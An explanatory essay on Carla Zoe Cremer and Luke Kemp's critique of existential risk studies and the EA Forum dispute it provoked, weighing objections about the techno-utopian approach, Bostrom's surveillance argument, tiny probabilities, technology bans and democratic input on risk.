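# Objections to Carla Zoe Cremer's Critiques of Existential Risk Studies, and Her Replies

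## What did Cremer and Kemp argue, and how was the paper received?

Existential risk studies (ERS) is a small academic field that examines how humanity might die out or permanently lose its prospects, whether through engineered pandemics, nuclear war or artificial intelligence (AI) beyond human control. It grew out of papers that the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in the early 2000s. Much of its money comes from donors connected with effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford and Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, both researchers in the field, published a long critique of its methods and moral assumptions.

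*The good delusion* (2022), a magazine article about effective altruism, describes a 2017 profile of Cremer in the German weekly *Stern*. The profile presented her, at 22, as a convert to the movement who had moved on from selling fair-trade coffee for charity to work she considered more effective. In her essay *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer recalled that by 2021 she and Kemp thought much of the field's methodology "made no sense". They hoped that criticism would make room for other approaches.

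The paper appeared on the preprint servers SSRN in December 2021 and arXiv in January 2022. The dispute that followed its release concerned this preprint, which became a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk* in 2024.

### Definitions and the techno-utopian approach

In 2002 Bostrom gave the field its standard definition of an existential risk, as one that would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticise the second half of this definition. Extinction is fairly easy to recognise, but a loss of potential depends on what one thinks humanity's potential is. In 2013 Bostrom tied that potential to "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. On that reading, a billion years of fair, sustainable life without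 major technical progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp suspect that many people would find it odd to group the two together.

Newer definitions are vaguer about values. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord speaks of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He leaves the content of that potential to a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion that would begin once humanity has reduced the risks. Cremer and Kemp think this order is wrong, because nobody can tell whether humanity is safe without first knowing which losses would count as catastrophes. They grant that almost everyone would want to avoid extinction or a nuclear winter, but argue that judging other outcomes requires values, and that an abstract definition only leaves those values unstated. Such a definition also leaves practical questions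 open, such as how much potential must be lost, and how permanently.

Their remedy is to separate four inquiries that the definitions run together:

- the ethics of human extinction
- the ethics of different kinds of society ("existential ethics")
- the study of what causes global catastrophes
- the study of what makes human extinction more likely

The last two suit scientific risk analysis, and on this view researchers can study them before philosophers settle the first two.

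Cremer and Kemp trace the hidden values to what they call the techno-utopian approach (TUA), a cluster of three beliefs. Transhumanism is the view that exploring posthuman ways of living, for instance as enhanced humans or digital minds, is valuable. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being, no matter whose it is or when they live. Strong longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is the overriding moral priority, whereas longtermism in general treats it as a key one.

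The beliefs support one another through an expected-value calculation, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. If there is a 1% chance that 10<sup>54</sup> people will come to exist, figures that Cremer and Kemp take from Bostrom, the expected number of future people is 10<sup>52</sup>. Lowering the risk of extinction by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point (10<sup>-20</sup>) would then save 10<sup>32</sup> expected lives, more than any help for people now alive could save.

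Cremer and Kemp describe the TUA as an "ideal type", meaning that individual authors may hold only parts of it. Whether the longtermists they cite fit the description became one of the main points of dispute. As evidence that the TUA is dominant, they note that by May 2021 Google Scholar listed 1,046 citations for Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers combined, against 24 for a 2018 paper with an alternative framework. They call the comparison imperfect. Bostrom's papers had had far longer to collect citations, and adjusting for the number of papers and their years in print shrinks the gap from more than fortyfold to about fivefold.

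The evidence that the approach is unrepresentative is weaker. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In another, from 2007, 90% of 760 respondents from the World Transhumanist Association were men. The first survey covers only philosophers, and the second describes transhumanists without measuring how many other people would agree with them. Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many would, so "fringe position" is a guess, though I expect few readers would doubt it. Their case for caution doesn't require the TUA to be false, and they say outright that being unrepresentative does not make a view wrong. They worry about relying on one uncommon view while the moral questions remain open.

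### Risk assessment, emergency powers and democracy

The second criticism concerns method. Climate scientists and disaster researchers break risk down into the hazard itself, people's exposure and vulnerability to it, and the response, which can do harm of its own. Cremer and Kemp argue that ERS scholars mostly list hazards and ask whether each could kill everybody. Their best counterexample is stratospheric aerosol injection, the spraying of particles that reflect sunlight and so mask global warming. An analyst who scores hazards one by one will miss its danger, because it doesn't look like a global catastrophe on its own. But if a nuclear war or a large eruption stopped the spraying for long enough, the masked warming would arrive quickly, on top of the first disaster.

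Cremer and Kemp think the same habit explains why the field ranks AI above climate change, since a complete story about human extinction is easier to tell where data don't constrain it. They would rather ask how much a given process, in a given state of the world, raises the overall probability of extinction. They also distrust expected-value sums when the probabilities are tiny and poorly known, because a speculative outcome with large enough stakes can then outweigh everything else. They suggest a plausibility threshold as a stopgap, but concede that there are good theoretical arguments against ignoring small probabilities.

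Cremer and Kemp also criticise the field's recommendations. In their reading, key texts present dangerous technology as more or less inevitable, and therefore recommend differential technological development (speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones) over outright bans. Cremer and Kemp respond with the example of the 1976 convention against military weather modification, which followed American attempts to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War and seems to have curtailed further research. One treaty gives their argument only limited support, but it does count against treating technological restraint as hopeless in general.

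Cremer and Kemp also warn that studying catastrophe could help cause one. Governments have often used threats to justify emergency powers and then kept them, and human extinction is about the largest threat anyone could invoke. They find nuclear weapons the most telling precedent, because in the United States these weapons gave the president alone the power to launch an attack and brought unprecedented military secrecy. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which governments with more emergency provisions saw more deaths, after controlling for severity. They think the TUA is especially easy to misuse, since almost any measure looks proportionate when the future at stake is astronomically large. They point to Bostrom's discussion of worldwide surveillance, though his defenders dispute their reading of it. They don't accuse the TUA's adherents of wanting such an outcome, and compare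 them to Marx, who did not intend Stalin's use of communism.

Cremer and Kemp want the field to include a wider range of people and ideas, and they want policy recommendations to go through deliberative assemblies of ordinary citizens before anyone acts on them.

### The dispute over pressure not to publish

Cremer announced the paper on the EA Forum, the movement's public discussion site, in a post called *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. It drew more than 300 comments, many of them about how EA deals with critics. She wrote that the published text was version 28 and that more than twenty people had reviewed it. She and Kemp had picked about half of them as likely sceptics. She said many reviewers argued in good faith and improved the paper, while others accused the pair of poor scholarship and bad intentions. She added that the best predictor of a hostile reaction was how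 strongly the reviewer identified with EA, but this was her impression of twenty-odd reviewers, with no published tally to support it.

Cremer's most serious claim was that people in the field, often senior scholars, had privately told her and Kemp that criticizing EA's central figures would make it impossible to secure EA funding, and that some of them had tried to stop publication. In the same passage, she wrote that she and Kemp did not know whether these fears were warranted. She also demanded reforms well beyond those in the paper, including breaking up EA's large funding bodies and protecting whistleblowers.

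Funders responded quickly. Will MacAskill, one of the founders of EA, said he was sorry about what had happened and invited applications from anyone who wanted to write in-depth criticism of EA or longtermism. A commenter named Nick, who made funding decisions, wrote that such criticism "wouldn't count as a black mark" against the authors or their institutions. The head of EA Funds, a grantmaking body, also offered to pay for critiques. Another commenter said that whoever had warned the authors did not speak for Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that had given FHI over $14 million. These public assurances can't prove how funders would have behaved in private, but they make retaliation more embarrassing. There was less progress on reform. Cremer, posting as CarlaZoeC, later wrote that she had met MacAskill and sent him concrete suggestions, and that nobody from his team ever got back to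 her.

A commenter about to start a job at Open Philanthropy made the fullest case that the fears were groundless. The commenter argued that the foundation had funded dozens of AI organisations, and that it seemed implausible that nobody at any of them had written things at odds with its agenda. CSER was not in the foundation's grants database, so it had no funding there to lose. This argument covers only one funder. Cremer agreed that she had seen no evidence to justify the senior scholars' reaction. She added that their arguments had not convinced her and that her own experience with people at Open Philanthropy suggested the opposite. So she was alleging that researchers had acted on a fear of funders, not that funders had threatened anyone.

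Some readers doubted that anyone had discouraged publication because of funding. A commenter called Lukas said it sounded like something "only cartoon villains would say". Another, Joey, replied that he had heard such advice several times from different people in EA. After a private call with Cremer, Lukas wrote that he now believed people with credentials or a track record in the field had given it. He thought the episode had arisen from an unusual combination of circumstances and did not describe all of EA. His account is the best outside evidence because he started as a sceptic, but it still rests on what Cremer showed him. She and Kemp chose not to name the scholars, so nobody else could check. According to a later forum post, *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, the affair caused significant conflict inside CSER for much of 2021.

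### Torres and the early draft

Emile Torres, a prominent critic of longtermism, had said on Twitter that they co-wrote an earlier version of the paper. A commenter later called it "extremely deceptive" that neither the paper nor the post disclosed this, and said the EA Forum had already banned Torres by the time of writing. The association with Torres, rather than the criticism of EA, might explain why some reviewers reacted so badly.

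CarlaZoeC replied that Torres and Kemp had written a very early draft, which she was invited to look at in December 2020. She found the arguments promising but thought the tone and content needed major rewriting. Torres had published large parts of the draft as a short book, which surprised the other two. After several video calls, the three agreed to part ways, remove the sections Torres had supplied, and cite the book where the paper drew on it. She wrote that the reviewers she had complained about did not know about the Torres draft, and that none of their objections concerned Torres. She added that the decision to part ways was also partly about how the paper would be received, because by early 2021 many in EA would discount an argument just because Torres's name was attached to it.

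If one accepts Cremer's account of who knew what, that rules out the commenter's alternative explanation, but it is a weaker answer to the charge of non-disclosure. The paper cites Torres, but it doesn't name any of the "almost two dozen reviewers" thanked in its acknowledgements or mention that the project began as a draft by Torres and Kemp. A sentence about the draft would have been easy to add, though Cremer had reason to expect that it would dominate discussion of the paper.

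### Complaints about the argument itself

Many commenters did engage with the paper's content. The bluntest, Rubi, wrote in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* that the paper was "poorly argued", mainly because it tried to cover too much. Rubi objected that Cremer and Kemp often cited a paper or two instead of making an argument, and that they ignored obvious replies. For example, Rubi said they did not give the case for differential technological development or mention how hard it is to give future generations a say in a democratic process.

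Cremer replied that a critique of a whole approach has to be broad, and that narrowing it to one topic would have made it a different paper. She and Kemp had meant to list open questions, as a research agenda does, and on matters like differential development they claimed only that the evidence was weak. By her account, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had read a draft, had also called the paper polemical and asked for a narrower focus, but he wanted it to compare the TUA with its alternatives too. She didn't see how they could narrow the paper and add that comparison.

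Rubi disagreed, writing that pointing out unanswered questions is already a way of arguing against a view, and that Cremer and Kemp had not checked carefully enough whether the questions really were unanswered. I think Rubi has the stronger argument. In their abstract, Cremer and Kemp accuse the TUA of advocating "dangerous mitigation strategies". That is a criticism rather than an open research question, so they should have set out the strongest reply they knew of.

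## Did the paper misdescribe longtermist views?

Rubi mostly complained that Cremer and Kemp had left things out. Other readers made a more serious charge, that the paper attributes views to longtermists that they don't hold. That charge is easiest to check for Nick Bostrom, where the dispute depends on one sentence.

### Bostrom and mass surveillance

In 2019 Bostrom published "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" in the journal *Global Policy*. The hypothesis is that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world changes how it governs itself. Bostrom calls an invention that destroys the world by default a "black ball". One example is "easy nukes", weapons of mass destruction that almost anyone could obtain and use. Stopping every potential user might then require watching everyone all the time. Bostrom imagines "freedom tags", devices with cameras and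 microphones that everyone must wear, and "freedom officers" who monitor the feeds and can send in drones or police.

Cremer and Kemp write that Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis "argues for the need for extreme, ubiquitous surveillance and policing systems" against existential threats. A commenter on their forum post called their discussion of it very uncharitable, because Bostrom only describes what would follow if the hypothesis were true, and says he isn't sure it is. The commenter also quoted Bostrom's warnings that despots could use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, that an intolerant majority could impose itself on every part of life, and that a world government in the wrong hands might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Another reader agreed that the argument was conditional, but added that many proponents of the hypothesis seem to think it is probably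 true.

Cremer replied that it "doesn't matter whether Nick Bostrom speculates or wants to implement surveillance globally". She cared about who his readers were and how they would take his work. She granted that the article contains some hedging, but pointed out that Bostrom chose a policy journal and opened with a box of policy implications. He then wrote an essay for the magazine *Aeon* that ends by addressing readers in a position to influence policing or global governance. She added that "turnkey totalitarianism" was the centrepiece of his TED talk and his interview with the podcaster Sam Harris.

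All this shows that Bostrom wanted policymakers to take the idea seriously, but not that he recommends mass surveillance in the world as it is. Even the lines that Cremer and Kemp quote are hedged. The policy box concerns what dealing with black balls would require, and the *Aeon* essay says that fundamental changes "might be the only way" to stabilise civilisation. Cremer's reply also weakens the case for her own sentence, because if careless readers tend to miss the condition, a summary that omits it will mislead more of them. She had no evidence about what readers concluded. The paper cites the TED talk's 2.5 million views, but those measure only the size of the audience.

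The first commenter suggested a fairer version, which would report Bostrom's hedges and then argue that he doesn't take the dangers seriously enough. Another commenter, a philosophy student, made roughly that argument. The student thought the quoted six sentences on dangers were far too little for a policy article about worldwide surveillance. In the student's view, Bostrom should either have dealt with the real history of totalitarian surveillance or have presented the piece as philosophy and dropped the policy box. This criticism is better than the paper's, and it doesn't depend on misreading Bostrom.

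When the paper became a book chapter in 2024, Cremer and Kemp changed only the punctuation of the sentence. They also kept a footnote in which they concede that some readers may take Bostrom's discussion as "merely speculative" and reply with the same points about the journal and the publicity. The critics are right on this charge, because Cremer and Kemp knew about the conditional reading but still state the conclusion in the main text without the condition.

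### Tiny probabilities

John Halstead, whose document on climate change the paper criticises, made the complaint about expected value. It concerns a puzzle that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger claims to be a wizard and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the reward is so large that even a minuscule chance of it outweighs the wallet, so Pascal should pay if he maximises expected value. "Fanaticism" is the name for the more general result that a tiny enough chance of a large enough outcome can outweigh anything else.

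Cremer and Kemp present this as a problem for the TUA, and say they know of no pragmatic and consistent solution. Halstead found that unfair. He wrote that Bostrom and other proponents of the TUA were the first to raise the problem in academic work, and that longtermist institutes have done a disproportionate share of the research on it. The paper's references partly support him. Cremer and Kemp cite Bostrom's article on Pascal's mugging and two working papers from the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, which Halstead named as a leader in this research. But they never say in the text that the people they are criticising raised the problem. This omission is a fault of presentation, but the fact that proponents of the TUA raised the problem first doesn't resolve it.

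Halstead also argued that the proposed remedy has its own problems. If we ignore very small probabilities, we should also ignore most reasons to vote. In most American states, the chance that one vote decides a presidential election is below 1 in 10 million. Suppose the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 330 million Americans, or $33 billion in all. Then a vote with a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election has an expected value of $33 billion ÷ 10 million = $3,300, which is well worth an hour in a queue.

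One reader accepted that result and added that if enough people stopped voting, each remaining vote would matter more. Another replied that if only one side in an election reasoned this way, the other side would win.

The example works against a numerical cut-off, but Cremer and Kemp suggested "a simple threshold or plausibility assessment", and they define "plausible" as consistent with our background knowledge. Voting passes that test easily, since everybody knows how one vote can decide a close election. However, the test is so weak that many of the AI scenarios they call speculative would pass it too. A numerical cut-off between 1 in 10 million and the 10<sup>-20</sup> in Bostrom's calculation would keep voting and exclude Bostrom's case, but they offer no principle for choosing the number.

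The voting example also separates the probability of an outcome from the probability that one person changes it. An election is certain to have a winner, but the chance that one voter changes the result is tiny. Similarly, someone can think a catastrophe fairly likely and still have almost no chance of being the person who prevents it. Cremer and Kemp report that scholars usually answer the mugging objection by saying that the risk from advanced AI is high enough to justify action anyway. They call this a sidestep because it leaves open what to do about risks that really are improbable. It does leave that open, but if the estimates for AI are even roughly right, the field's largest priority doesn't depend on the reasoning that the mugging objection targets. Cremer and Kemp also doubt those estimates, but that is a separate argument.

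### Does the case for reducing extinction risk need the TUA?

Some reviewers had told Cremer and Kemp that the TUA didn't exist or wasn't dominant. Rubi, otherwise a harsh critic, thought their description of it was accurate. Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher who also recommended grants, objected in the comments on Cremer and Kemp's post that people can reject most of the TUA and still end up with similar priorities.

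Gleave imagined someone who isn't a transhumanist and hopes that 8 billion ordinary humans will go on living happily on Earth for another 100,000 years. This person values future generations at only 1% of the present one. If lives last 80 years, 100,000 years contains 1,250 generations, or 10 trillion people. At a weight of 1%, they count for as much as 100 billion present lives. Extinction now would also kill the 8 billion people already here, so the total loss equals 108 billion present lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is then worth about 1.08 billion present lives, which easily makes it a leading priority.

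The resemblance to the TUA ends when the reductions in risk get very small. With Bostrom's figures, a reduction of 10<sup>-20</sup> was worth 10<sup>32</sup> lives. To Gleave's imagined person, it is worth about a billionth of one life. Cremer and Kemp warn that the TUA could recommend sacrificing a billion living people for an infinitesimally better chance of reaching a techno-utopia. On the arithmetic alone, Gleave's person would refuse unless the sacrifice cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.9 percentage points. This person also wouldn't call the end of technological progress an existential catastrophe, because the future they hope for doesn't depend on such progress.

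Gleave is right that the case for preventing extinction doesn't depend on the TUA. But the conclusions that most alarm Cremer and Kemp, such as chasing tiny probabilities or treating stagnation as a disaster on the scale of extinction, do depend on it. His example therefore supports their proposal to study extinction separately from lost potential, and he also thought the field might do better with narrower terms like "extinction risk".

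The paper partly anticipates his argument. Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral theories give reasons to worry about extinction, but doubt that these theories support strong longtermism or lead to the same policies. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who holds that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from existing. On a view like hers, the 100 billion would not be counted. A one-percentage-point reduction in risk would still save an expected 80 million people now alive, which is a strong reason to act but a much less exceptional one.

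Cremer also denied that she and Kemp were attacking longtermism as such. "We are both longtermists", she wrote, though probably not of the techno-utopian kind. She thought that longtermism doesn't have to be techno-utopian but that most longtermists are in practice, judging by their visions of the future and the value they put on technological and economic growth. Another commenter agreed that most authors in the field endorse some version of these beliefs, but said that most modern work on longtermism doesn't rely on them. Both can be true, since a researcher may look forward to digital minds and still base a paper about pandemics only on the uncontroversial wish that people survive. Cremer and Kemp show that techno-utopian beliefs are common in the field's best-known texts, but not how many of the field's practical recommendations would change without those beliefs.

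### Differential development and warnings against fanaticism

Rubi gave the case for differential technological development as an example of an omitted counterargument. Cremer and Kemp write that "it is unclear why" speeding up some technologies and slowing down others would work better than bans. Rubi found it hard to believe that none of more than twenty reviewers had been able to explain this to them.

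A fairly obvious explanation is that a ban on a valuable technology works only if nearly everyone who could build it complies, while protective work doesn't need that kind of agreement. One government or foundation can pay for vaccines or safety research whatever its rivals do. Another commenter made the point about bans with respect to states, arguing that technology brings economic and military advantages, so the United States, China and Russia are unlikely to give it up together without some form of global governance, which Cremer and Kemp also distrust.

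The paper's section on technological determinism does, however, summarise the main reason to doubt that bans will hold, which is the theory that military and economic competition makes states build almost any technology that offers a large strategic advantage. Cremer and Kemp answer it with examples from history, such as the early steam engines that replaced more reliable and efficient water mills. On this account, factory owners chose the engines because they could put them in cities with plenty of desperate workers. This is evidence that the best technology doesn't always win, but it isn't evidence that competing states will give up a powerful one.

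Cremer and Kemp also object that nobody can reliably predict years in advance which technologies will be dangerous and which protective. This is a good objection to differential development, but it also applies to early bans, because legislators need to know what to prohibit.

In the comments on Cremer and Kemp's post, Cremer agreed that arguments for differential development exist. But she said that answering every possible counterargument would be an "incredibly high bar" that nobody applied to the rest of the field's literature, and would have made an already broad paper longer. She also saw a contradiction in Rubi calling the paper polemical while saying that it didn't argue against the TUA thoroughly enough.

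Rubi replied that the two criticisms are compatible, because an author who takes the best counterarguments seriously seems both less hostile and more thorough. Rubi had asked for answers to only some counterarguments, "especially the most obvious ones". A forum moderator thought Cremer's reply that there was no room was reasonable, but a paragraph on why bans are hard to enforce would have been enough. Rubi overstated how little the paper offers on the subject, but is right that it never gives the case for the policy it criticises.

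Other readers had a similar complaint about the paper's warning that the TUA could justify atrocities. One wrote that longtermists had been telling each other since the movement began not to be fanatical or violate common-sense morality. The commenter listed examples going back to 2008 and found none in the paper's references. They also admitted to not having read the section in question, where Cremer and Kemp say they don't think most believers in the TUA are unaware of these weaknesses. The paper acknowledges this awareness in half a sentence, but not the work longtermists had put into preventing such conclusions.

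Cremer explained the missing sources by saying that she and Kemp had searched only for papers written with peer review in mind. That would account for the gap, since many of the warnings are forum posts and online essays. But they didn't follow this rule consistently, because they cite an EA Forum post as evidence that many in EA dismiss controlling technology, and they cite Halstead's Google Doc in order to criticise it. If they use informal writing as evidence against a community, they should also consider informal writing that supports it.

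Halstead also thought the warning about atrocities would apply equally to other moral views. Humans torture and kill billions of animals every year, so someone could use the same reasoning to justify terrorism on behalf of animals. Another commenter replied that longtermists place many orders of magnitude more value on the future than animal advocates place on animal suffering. That reply is convincing for Bostrom's 10<sup>54</sup> people, but much less so for Gleave's example.

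### Stopping dangerous technology

Cremer and Kemp claim that the field usually dismisses the option of stopping a dangerous technology. Several readers said this didn't match their experience. One had regularly seen proposals in the community to stop or regulate AI development, and another pointed out that many in EA had been leading calls to ban gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Cremer and Kemp had noted this exception in a footnote. They asked why the field would halt risky biology but not risky AI, and suggested that it might be because the field wants advanced AI, which is central to the techno-utopian future in a way that gain-of-function research isn't.

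The second of these readers offered a simpler explanation, that people don't think AI can be stopped, and knew many researchers in AI safety and biosecurity who would be "stoked to learn" otherwise. This is only one person's impression, but it counts against the suggestion that longtermists reject a halt because they want the technology. It also supports the paper's basic description, because people who think a halt is impossible won't spend much time planning one.

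The same commenter looked up the source for the paper's main precedent, the 1976 convention on weather modification. The historical article that Cremer and Kemp cite describes repeated cycles of hype about weather control and serious technical obstacles, so research may have faded mainly because the technology didn't work, not because of the treaty. The treaty also prohibits only "military or any other hostile use" of the technology, as its full title indicates. And companies have much stronger commercial reasons to develop AI than they had to control the weather, so the precedent is too weak to support the claim that moratoria on AI are feasible.

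Another reader saw a tension between calling for moratoria and rejecting surveillance, since someone has to check that researchers comply. This reader thought Cremer and Kemp could reply that an early moratorium needs less drastic enforcement than a late one, but they should have acknowledged the problem.

Since then, calls for a halt have become much more prominent. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which the paper lists among the field's institutions, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The second condition is close to what Cremer and Kemp wanted. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-standing AI safety researchers, argued for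 an international halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The demand has also spread well beyond the field. Signatories of the 2025 statement included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. These later campaigns can't show how common the idea was among longtermists in 2021, but they make the paper's description of the field out of date. AI companies have kept releasing stronger models, however, and the campaigns haven't yet shown that a halt is achievable, which was the sceptics' main doubt.

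## Is democratic input suited to technical questions about risk?

Cremer and Kemp wanted public approval for the field's policy recommendations in general, not only for decisions about superintelligence. They took their definition of democracy from the political theorist Hélène Landemore, in which the members of a "cognitively diverse" group, who approach problems in different ways, have equal decision-making power. The members deliberate, then combine their preferences by a procedure such as majority voting. Cremer and Kemp added that democracy comes in degrees.

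The forum debate about this proposal conflated three tasks: estimating how likely a catastrophe is, deciding which risks are worth taking, and handing out research money. Cremer and Kemp added to the confusion by writing that democracy will improve "both the governance and the study of existential risks". The case for democratic input is much stronger for some of these tasks than for others.

### Estimating a risk

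Halstead, who has an Oxford doctorate in political philosophy, made the objection about expertise most forcefully. In the comments on Cremer and Kemp's forum post, he asked whether their complaint about a homogeneous group of experts also applied to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. He wrote that its contributors are disproportionately well-educated white men from the West, and asked whether Cremer and Kemp wanted to replace them with a citizens' assembly with no expertise in climate science.

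Cremer answered that the paper "never spoke about getting rid of experts". She wrote that many countries now run citizens' assemblies on climate change, and that these don't try to take over the IPCC's role. Other commenters pointed out that the IPCC has hundreds of authors from all over the world and works by consensus. Halstead then partly withdrew the comparison, but he still found it hard to reconcile a central role for expertise with political equality.

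A citizens' assembly reconciles democratic input with expertise fairly simply. Its members, chosen by lot, have equal votes on the recommendations, while the experts give evidence but don't vote. Halstead's other example, the independent central bank, can work in a similar way. In Britain, the elected government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. The public doesn't have to do the experts' calculations in either case.

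Cremer and Kemp also make a claim that needs more defence, which is that cognitive diversity and flat institutions would help the field predict more accurately how humanity might go extinct. They rely on a result by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, which Landemore also uses in her case for democracy.

Hong and Page imagine a problem with many possible solutions, each with a score. Every problem-solver has some rules of thumb for getting from one solution to a better one, and gets stuck when none of them helps. When one member of a group is stuck, another tries to improve on the solution reached so far, and the group stops only when nobody can. Hong and Page proved that, under certain conditions, a random group from a large pool will almost certainly beat an equally large group of the best individual performers. The best performers tend to think alike, so they get stuck in the same places.

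The theorem's result follows mostly from its conditions. It assumes that no solver always finds the best solution alone, and that for every solution short of the best, someone in the pool can improve on it. A large enough random group will then include someone who can make progress wherever the others get stuck. In the limiting case that the proof uses, the group of top performers consists of copies of the single best solver, who by assumption sometimes gets stuck. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem is therefore close to trivial and can't support claims about real groups. In 2019 the philosopher Patrick Grim and colleagues varied the problems in the model and found that the best performers can outperform the random group when a problem is less random, so that being good at one problem helps with similar ones.

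The result is also hard to apply to existential risk. Hong and Page assume that solvers share one scoring system and recognise an improvement when somebody shows it to them. That is roughly true of programmers looking for a bug, but people who estimate the chance that AI will wipe out humanity can't test their answers. Cremer and Kemp mention none of these conditions. They write that "accuracy gains from diversity trump gains from improving individual accuracy", but the theorem doesn't show that in general.

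Halstead objected that arguments for the wisdom of democratic procedures often assume that voters aren't systematically biased. Suppose 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 55% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 84% of the time. If bias lowers each person's chance to 45%, the majority will be right only about 16% of the time, and adding more such voters makes it even less likely to be right.

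It also matters whether people judge independently. If all 101 people copy their answer from one source that is right 55% of the time, the majority is also right only 55% of the time. Experts have this problem as much as the public does, since researchers who trained at the same few universities and read the same papers are likely to make the same mistakes. That is a good reason to bring people from other disciplines into a small field, but not to let randomly chosen citizens estimate the probability of an engineered pandemic.

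After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, CarlaZoeC complained that people who dismiss decentralised reasoning hadn't engaged with Landemore or with Hong and Page. She thought scholars of democracy had long ago considered the reply that "most people are stupid". Her complaint may be fair to many of her critics, but Halstead's objection about bias doesn't depend on anyone being stupid, because intelligent people can all be wrong in the same direction, especially about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

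The AI safety researcher Adam Gleave wondered what "democratising research" meant in practice. He assumed that Cremer and Kemp didn't want citizen juries to take part in research, and he thought nearly everyone in the field would welcome colleagues from other disciplines. On that reading, the proposal is sensible and not very controversial. He also wanted to know which kind of diversity they would add first, such as academic discipline, country, religion or philosophical outlook. The answer matters for accuracy because a field can recruit from every continent and still hire only people who accept the same arguments.

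### Deciding which risks to accept

Cremer and Kemp's case is strongest on whether a risk is worth taking. Even if the experts agreed that a new technology had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, they would have no special authority on whether its benefits were worth that chance, and everyone would have to live with the choice.

Halstead doubted that majorities deserve this much deference. He wrote that a few hundred years ago, most people held abhorrent views about women, animals and people of other races. He asked whether the abolitionist Benjamin Lay and the philosophers Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill should have refrained from pushing for change. Another commenter replied that most minority views in history must have been wrong, and that we mainly hear about the ones that turned out to be right.

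Both are right, so the number of people who hold a moral view is little evidence of whether it is true, as Cremer and Kemp also say. Under their proposal, Lay could have kept trying to persuade people, but any policy he recommended would have had to wait for public approval. When the minority is right, that delay can do great harm.

Cremer and Kemp think the delay is worth it because citizens would block extreme measures. They cite research that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war, as well as surveys in which people show little support for using nuclear weapons. One commenter checked the claim about war and found it too strong. The research cited for it concerns the "democratic peace", the finding that democracies rarely fight each other, but they can still invade dictatorships. The commenter cited Greg Cashman's review of the evidence in *What Causes War?*, which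 reports that most studies find either no link or an "exceedingly weak" one between democracy and how often a country goes to war.

Cremer and Kemp also cite, as a sign of healthy caution, the common complaint that citizens are too afraid of genetically modified crops and nuclear power. This fear shows that the public isn't indifferent to technological danger, but it also reveals a weakness in the argument, because voters who reject nuclear power may get more coal and therefore more climate change. Aversion to one risk doesn't guarantee less risk overall, as Cremer and Kemp themselves insist when they discuss dangerous responses to catastrophe.

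Another commenter worried that voters all have a reason to signal loyalty, even if they would all be better off with careful judgements. One person's vote hardly ever changes the outcome, but the opinion that goes with it can show friends and allies whose side that person is on. The commenter thought that democracy works well for dividing things up and preventing abuses of power, but that when people share an interest, as they do in avoiding extinction, they should give good thinkers more influence.

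This is a better argument against referendums than against citizens' assemblies. In an assembly of 100 people, each vote counts for much more, and members spend days listening to evidence before they vote. The shared interest is also narrower than the commenter suggests. Nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction, but a ban on a line of research imposes burdens, and people will disagree about who should bear them.

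The paper also leaves out Rubi's point that future generations have no vote. The omission is awkward because Cremer and Kemp expect voters to reject global catastrophic risks partly out of self-interest, which gives them a reason to prevent a pandemic next year but not a danger 200 years away. In a later thread, a commenter mentioned the Future Design movement, which proposes assigning some members of a decision-making body to speak for future people. An assembly could easily adopt that, but living people would still choose the representatives, and future people could not object to how they were represented.

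The evidence from actual assemblies is encouraging but limited. Cremer and Kemp claim that people often become more concerned and more willing to act once they deliberate, and they cite a 2020 OECD report in support. The French citizens' convention on climate proposed changes across many sectors of the economy and a law against ecocide, the severe destruction of nature. So ordinary people can work through technical material and produce detailed policies, but these examples don't show that deliberation makes their estimates of risk more accurate.

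One defender of assemblies on the forum hoped that a climate assembly would reach conclusions similar to the scientists', because scientists supply most of its information. If so, the assembly makes the policy more legitimate without improving the science. That hope also depends on a scientific consensus. AI researchers disagree widely about extinction risk, so whoever picks the witnesses for an assembly on AI could largely determine its conclusions.

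### Who should hand out the money?

Halstead thought Cremer and Kemp's principles implied that philanthropists should give their money to governments, which at least face elections. Cremer replied that this "does not follow at all", because democracy is a procedure and involves more than governments that hold occasional votes. Halstead then asked whether she wanted a citizens' assembly representing the whole world to decide how Open Philanthropy spends its funds. He expected such an assembly to spend much less on AI safety, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Another commenter pointed out that he had only intuition to support this prediction. Judging an assembly by how closely it copies Open Philanthropy's current grants also assumes that those grants are already right.

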